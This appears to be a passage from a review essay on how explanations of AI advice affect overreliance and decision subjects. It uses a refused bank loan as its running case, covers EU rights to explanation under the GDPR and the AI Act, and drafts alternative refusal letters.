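De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) compared full explanations, partial explanations meant to make people work out the rest, and no explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Both kinds of explanation reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. The success of full explanations fits the cost-benefit model, since a proposed path or a corrected sentence is fairly easy to check.

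In the maze experiments, need for cognition did not clearly affect how much explanations helped people in large mazes. In medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to people high in need for cognition, the opposite of what de Jong and colleagues found. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking check the advice anyway when a task is manageable, so an easier way to check helps them little.

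Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, studied a task much closer to the officer's. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups gave the most weight to the details of the application, then to the explanation, and less to the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence and accuracy.

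Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy in this study and made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, although people found them harder to understand. Explanations that showed how much each detail counted, like the bank's list of deductions, brought no such improvement. The officer might therefore make better decisions if he could see that the program would have approved the applicant without the missed payment. But Haag's combined estimate for counterfactual explanations was about zero, so a bank should test them before relying on them.

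Other differences between people may matter more. Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, including a refused loan. No style suited everyone, and ratings depended on the situation, how people made decisions and how much mental effort the explanation took. But the study measured what people valued in an explanation. The experiments that made people think first suggest that this can differ from what helps them decide well.

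### Whether a coherent explanation ends thinking

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* argues that coherent explanations make people stop checking too early, and it attributes this to freezing. On this view, the loan officer is more likely to miss the wrongly recorded payment if the program explains its recommendation well.

The paper sorted 1,223 research papers on AI and its users by the aims they favoured, and found that 67.3 per cent of those from early 2026 favoured making AI easy and effortless to use. This may show what researchers care about, but it doesn't show whether users freeze, because no user in the analysis read an explanation or decided whether to check one. The paper suggests that later studies could track people's eye movements, pupils and brain activity to see how hard they are thinking.

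Existing experiments don't settle whether explanations generally make people freeze. If explanations had this effect, people who received one should have accepted more wrong advice than people who received only a recommendation. Some early studies found this, but in the maze experiments, highlighted paths reduced overreliance and written paths made no difference. A list of turns isn't much of a story, though, so the proposal might still be true of the fluent explanations that language models write.

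Freezing is also hard to distinguish from simply deciding that checking is not worth the effort. People in the maze experiments accepted wrong advice less often when a right answer paid more. The cost-benefit model predicts this, but so does Kruglanski's theory, in which the need for closure falls when mistakes have worse consequences.

### Users with and without an opinion

Kruglanski's more distinctive prediction is that noise or fatigue makes people who already have an opinion harder to persuade. In the 1993 mock-jury experiments, a noisy printer had this effect, and it made people without a firm opinion easier to persuade. If the same is true of advice from a machine, a tired officer who has not yet formed a view of the applicant would probably accept the program's recommendation, especially if it comes with a coherent explanation. If he has already decided to approve her, he would probably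 resist a contrary recommendation, even one that is right and well explained.

This prediction is an inference from experiments in which people argued with another person. If it is correct, asking officers to decide before they see the advice could make those who badly want closure stick to their first decision, so the bank would have less overreliance but more underreliance. The lower acceptance of good advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment fits this, but people may have rejected it simply because they reasoned badly by themselves.

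*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) provides a little evidence. Its 750 participants watched a video of a medical chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease, and gave one of four kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust in the migraine diagnosis (p = 0.65) or the temporal arteritis diagnosis (p = 0.09), though it may have made some difference to the latter. The evidence is also indirect, because knowing about a disease is different from having a firm opinion about a diagnosis.

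To test the prediction, researchers could ask loan officers to judge applications with a program's help. They would measure each officer's need for cognitive closure with a questionnaire rather than raise it with noise, because noise would also make checking harder. Half the officers would read a colleague's detailed argument for approving or refusing each applicant, which would give them a firm opinion. The other half would see only the applicant's file. All the officers would write down a first decision and then see the program's recommendation, with or without an explanation. The researchers would arrange for the colleague and the program each to be wrong about some applicants, and would look at the cases where the program disagreed with an officer's first decision.

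If the 1993 result carries over, officers with a high need for closure should change their minds more often than other officers after seeing only the file, and less often after reading the argument. This should happen whether the program is right or wrong.

The same experiment could distinguish freezing from the cost-benefit model if officers could open the applicant's payment records with one click. The model predicts that officers who see an explanation mentioning a missed payment will check more often than those who see only a recommendation, because they know which record to open. If coherent explanations make people freeze, officers who see one will check less often, especially if they have a high need for closure and started with no firm opinion.

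### When the AI declines to answer

A system can also avoid giving bad advice by admitting that it can't answer, though people who dislike open questions may not welcome this. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, with answers, some correct and some false, that the researchers had prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some participants, the AI declined to answer two or four of the questions. It gave half of these participants a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

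People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. Nahar and colleagues warn that training AI on users' preferences may teach it to guess.

| Average satisfaction when the AI declined (1 to 5) | No reason given | Reason given |
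|---|---|---|
| Declined 2 of 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Declined 4 of 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

When the AI seldom declined to answer, giving a reason for declining made people noticeably more satisfied, although they learned nothing more about the question itself. When it declined more often, giving a reason improved satisfaction only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Declining some questions also did not make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate.

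Need for cognitive closure had less influence than Kruglanski's theory might suggest. The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same for people low in the need (1.96 points) and people high in it (1.93 points), although those high in it should have been especially dissatisfied when they got no answer. People high in the need did rate an AI that sometimes declined lower overall than one that always answered, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and false answers (0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people low in the need).

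The participants had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the answers, so they lost nothing by preferring a false answer. A loan officer, who has to act on the score, might be glad that the program declined to score an application with conflicting payment records. The cost-benefit model implies that he would welcome this more if he would be held responsible for a mistake.

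## What to tell a person about whom a machine has decided

A loan officer who doubts a program's advice can open the applicant's file. An applicant who is refused, the decision subject, usually has only the bank's letter to help her decide whether to accept the refusal, dispute it or prepare a better application.

### What European law requires

A bank in the European Union must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. The bank may still make them in some cases, for example if it needs to in order to enter into a contract, but it must then let the customer give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. Under Article 15, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal experts disagree about what that phrase requires, as Douglas (2025) notes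 in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

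The letter about the applicant's "overall credit profile" is too vague to meet this standard, and a printout of the program's code would be no better. Telling her that she would have had 620 points without the missed payment is much closer to what the court described. The court did not require lenders to show that their rules are right.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes further in one respect, because it covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system even if a person has the final say. An applicant whose loan officer followed a program's advice could therefore ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, if she thinks the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides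 it (Springlex, 2024, an online edition of the Act).

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date did not move, and the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change Article 86. However, for uses such as credit scoring, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

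Even after that date, the Act will apply to a bank's existing system only if the system's design changes significantly. The Act may never apply to this bank's program if staff wrote the rules by hand, because it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to Article 22. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet agreed its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply. A new consumer credit directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026,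 also lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a review when a lender assesses them automatically.

An applicant generally has to ask for an explanation of her own case, and she might not ask if she thinks she already knows the reason.

### How explanations affect judgments of fairness

*‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation that organisations might use to comply with the GDPR. The last column of the table applies each style to the refused loan, with invented details where the case has none.

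| Style | What it describes | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each detail counted for or against the person | "Missed payment: −40. Change of job: −30." |
| Sensitivity | How much a detail would have to differ to change the result | "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan." |
| Case-based | The most similar case in the data the system learned from | "A past customer with a very similar record did not repay." |
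| Demographic | Results for people in the same categories | "We refuse 60 per cent of people who have changed jobs in the past year." |

Participants in three studies read about fictional people in five situations, including a refused loan, a frozen bank account and a lost seat on an overbooked flight. Every decision went against the person, because people are most likely to ask for an explanation when that happens.

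The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles. When each participant saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of style. The applicant gets one letter from one bank, so the second result is closer to her position, and it suggests that banks should not expect much from changing the style alone.

Some participants thought it arbitrary or undignified to judge a person by generalising from other people, and no style of explanation could put that right. An applicant who feels this way may understand her 580 points perfectly and still think the bank should have talked to her.

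Two years earlier, René Kizilcec had studied how much detail people want after a disappointment. In an online course, 103 students marked one another's work, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for careless or biased markers. Some students saw only their final grade. Others also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the explanation and their classmates' original marks.

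Students who got the grade they expected, or a better one, trusted the system about equally whatever they saw. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade. The explanation restored their trust, but also showing them the original marks removed this benefit.

The study is weak evidence that a bank should keep its letters short, because it was small and measured trust, which is not always a good thing to increase. Students who saw the original marks could compare them with the final grade, and some may have lost trust because they found something to object to. The extra detail they received was also a set of marks and corrections. A list of two deductions is much easier to follow, so the applicant might welcome it.

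In Malin and colleagues' experiment with rejection letters, an explanation likewise made the AI's decision seem less unfair, but the average ratings stayed well below the middle of the scale.

### The case for adding justifications

None of the four styles explains why the bank sets its limit at 600 points. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that the applicant needs to know this as well as how the program reached its result. On their account, a justification describes the norms and values that guide the use of a system. They claim that justifications answer questions that a description of the mechanism leaves open, help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and encourage institutions to take responsibility for the systems they use.

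The first claim rests partly on the idea that people see machines as agents with purposes, and the evidence cited is the experiment with moving shapes. This is weak support, because those shapes appeared to chase one another, and a scoring program has no visible movement for people to interpret.

A better argument is that people chose the purpose of every such system. Kolářová and Schmude borrow a distinction between three ways of automating decisions, and the bank could have used any of them. If managers wrote the 40-point deduction, the program carries out their rule. If the program learned the deduction from loan officers' past decisions, it repeats the rules those officers followed. If it learned from records of who repaid, the managers still chose repayment as the goal. In each case, the bank can explain why it wanted the program to work that way, even if nobody can follow all its calculations.

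A justification can concern one decision or the whole system. The applicant might accept that the bank has good reasons to use a scoring program but think it wrong to count a change of job against someone whose factory closed. Or she might think the bank's refusal was reasonable but that banks should not leave such decisions to a program.

Kolářová and Schmude recommend that justifications state values, present more than one point of view, invite disagreement and suit the reader. Their examples concern a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until legal action stopped it in 2020. One example sets out arguments for and against the claim that wrong ratings could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the employment service said it had followed. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding another sheet on whether the system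 meets those principles in practice. This seems essential, because otherwise the jobseeker would have to rely on the employment service's own claims.

For the same reason, they favour pairing each justification with a record. The bank could tell the applicant that it applies one rule to everyone, and give her a record of how it calculated her score. If the calculation did not follow the rule, she could hold the bank to what it had told her.

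Their paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. The closest evidence they cite is a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and others of a system for distributing donated food. The people affected could choose the system's priorities, such as access to food or shorter journeys, and they became more willing to accept its decisions, even those that favoured someone else. But these people had helped to set the rules. The bank's customers have not, so telling them about a value may do much less to make them accept a decision.

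### Five versions of the refusal letter

Each of the five views of why people seek explanations suggests a different letter to the applicant. Suppose, as before, that the bank deducts points for a job held less than a year, and that she has asked why it refused her the same loan it approved last June.

| What she wants | What the bank would write |
|---|---|
| Prediction and control | "You have 580 points and our limit is 600. The 40 points you lost for a missed payment will not come back for several years, but the 30 you lost for changing jobs will come back in four months. If nothing else changes, you can have the loan then." |
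| Learning | "You had 650 points for income and savings. We took off 40 for the card payment due on 14 March last year and 30 for your change of job, which left 580. Our limit is 600, so neither deduction would have led to a refusal by itself." |
| An end to uncertainty | "We refused your loan because you missed a card payment. This decision is final, and you do not need to do anything else." |
| An answer to her question | "Last June you had already missed the payment, but you still had 610 points. You have changed jobs since then. That took off 30 points and put you below our limit of 600." |
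| Fair treatment | "We set the limit at 600 because people with fewer points have more often failed to repay, and we apply it to everyone. If you think we are wrong, call this number. A member of staff who can change the decision will hear your side and review it." |

The first letter separates the lasting cause from the temporary one, in line with Weiner's work. The second leaves only one possible explanation. The third gives one reason and presents it as final. The fourth names the only difference between the two decisions she is comparing. Only the fifth defends the rule and offers her a hearing.

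All five are more specific than the letter about her "overall credit profile". The letters for control and learning also contain most of the same facts, because she needs to know about both deductions whether she wants to change her score or understand it.

The letter that ends uncertainty is the hardest to defend legally. It leaves out one of the two deductions that caused the refusal, and it tells the customer she can't contest the decision, though she may have a right to. The fair-treatment letter doesn't explain how the bank used her data. The other three letters explain this at least in part, but the bank would still have to tell her how to ask for a review.

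### What happens if the bank made a mistake

The letters conflict most clearly if the applicant paid on time and the bank recorded the payment wrongly. Her score should then be 620, and she should have the loan today.

The control letter mentions the missed payment but encourages her to wait four months for something she is already entitled to. The learning letter gives the date of the payment, which would help her spot the error, but doesn't tell her whom to contact. The letter that ends uncertainty names the payment but tells her to do nothing. The answer to her own question draws her attention to the change of job, which the bank got right. The fair-treatment letter tells her whom to call but gives her no reason to call.

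So none of the five would reliably get her the loan. She needs the details from the learning letter and the review from the fair-treatment letter. A bank could put them together:

"We refused your loan because you have 580 points and our limit is 600. Our records show that you missed the card payment due on 14 March last year, which took off 40 points. Your change of job took off another 30. Either deduction alone would have left you above the limit. If you think our records or our decision are wrong, you can call this number. A member of staff who can change the decision will review it and reply within two weeks. If nothing changes, you will have 610 points in four months and can have the loan then. We can also send you our reasons for the limit."

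This letter is still a compromise, because an applicant with a strong need for cognitive closure may dislike being told that the decision could change. The promise of a reply within two weeks helps a little, because she knows when the matter will end. If Kruglanski is right that such people seize on the first adequate reason, the bank should also name both deductions early, in case she stops reading.

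The letter doesn't answer her question about last June, although she can work out the answer from it. A member of staff could answer it better on the phone, after hearing which comparison she has in mind. Their answer should still mention the missed payment.

Helping her to meet the rule also conflicts with helping her to challenge it. The advice to wait four months is useful if the rule is reasonable, but if the rule is unreasonable, for instance because it penalizes people for losing their jobs, the advice encourages her to accept it. In that case the bank's reasons for the limit matter more, and a short letter has little room for them.

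### Whether explanations make bad decisions easier to accept

Explanations can make people accept decisions they ought to dispute. Binns and colleagues warn about explanation styles that exploit cognitive biases to make a decision seem fairer. The danger is greatest with justifications, because an institution defending its own rule has an interest in being believed. Kolářová and Schmude count it as an advantage that justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, at least for people who share the institution's aims.

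Douglas raises a related objection: explanations of complex AI models are often only approximations, so they may be wrong and create misplaced trust. He concludes that fully automated decisions should use only models simple enough to trace from start to finish. The bank's program meets that standard. But he also objects to automating predictions of what people will do, such as whether someone will default on a car loan. If an applicant shared that objection, a clear explanation of her score would not answer it.

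The usual reply is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly, treating the right to an explanation as a means of using the right to contest. Kolářová and Schmude add that understanding the reasons for a system helps people choose between going to court and complaining another way.

The reply is right about some explanations, but it does not apply to letters that give reasons too vague to check or leave the applicant nowhere to complain. To find out whether a letter helps people contest bad decisions or merely calms them, a bank would have to count appeals from people it refused by mistake separately from other appeals. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of errors in its records, and tries three letters. The figures below are invented.

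| Letter | Appeals from the 50 refused by mistake | Appeals from the other 950 | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague refusal | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Warm letter defending the rule | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Letter with the date and size of each deduction | 30 | 95 | 125 |

With the letter that gave the details, the bank would find six times as many mistakes as with the warm letter, and the same number of people with correct records would appeal. A bank that looked only at the number of appeals would choose the warm letter, and surveys of how fair the letters seemed could easily lead it to the same wrong choice.

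Even the best letter would leave 20 of the 50 errors undiscovered in this example. Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions, not the people they decide about, should be responsible for checking whether automated decisions are legitimate. They say that giving individuals this responsibility would be like cookie notices, which give people so many choices that they stop reading and waive their rights. An inspector could check all 1,000 records without waiting for a complaint.

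### Which recommendations researchers have tested

None of the experiments described here compared all five letters. Researchers have tested parts of the advice, usually in other settings.

| Recommendation | What experiments have tested | What is still only an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her what would change the result | Celar and Byrne found that people were more satisfied with such explanations of a program that judged drivers' alcohol limits | That refused applicants would act on the advice and get a loan |
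| Name both deductions | Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were more curious when they expected to learn more | That she would prefer the fuller account of her own refusal |
| Give a firm and final answer | Kruglanski's group found that noise and tiredness made people settle on early information | That refused applicants would be happier with a final letter |
| Answer her own question | Slugoski and colleagues found that people adapt explanations to what the asker knows | That she would be more satisfied if a bank did the same |
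| Justify the rule and offer a review | Studies of human decisions found that people reacted better when they heard reasons or had a say | That this also holds when a machine decides |

The recommendation to give a final answer has the least support, since the need for cognitive closure hardly affected how much people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment disliked getting no answer. The evidence for a review is better, because the experiments on having a say changed what people could do instead of just asking what they would like. But a bank's phone line might not have the same effect as a hearing before the decision, and people may react differently if they suspect that the staff member will simply repeat the program's decision.

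The experiments on automated decisions tested whether to explain, how much and in what style. Malin, Kizilcec, and Binns and colleagues all measured how fair or trustworthy the decision seemed. To test the combined letter properly, researchers would have to put errors into some of the records and see how many people found them, called the number and got the decision changed.
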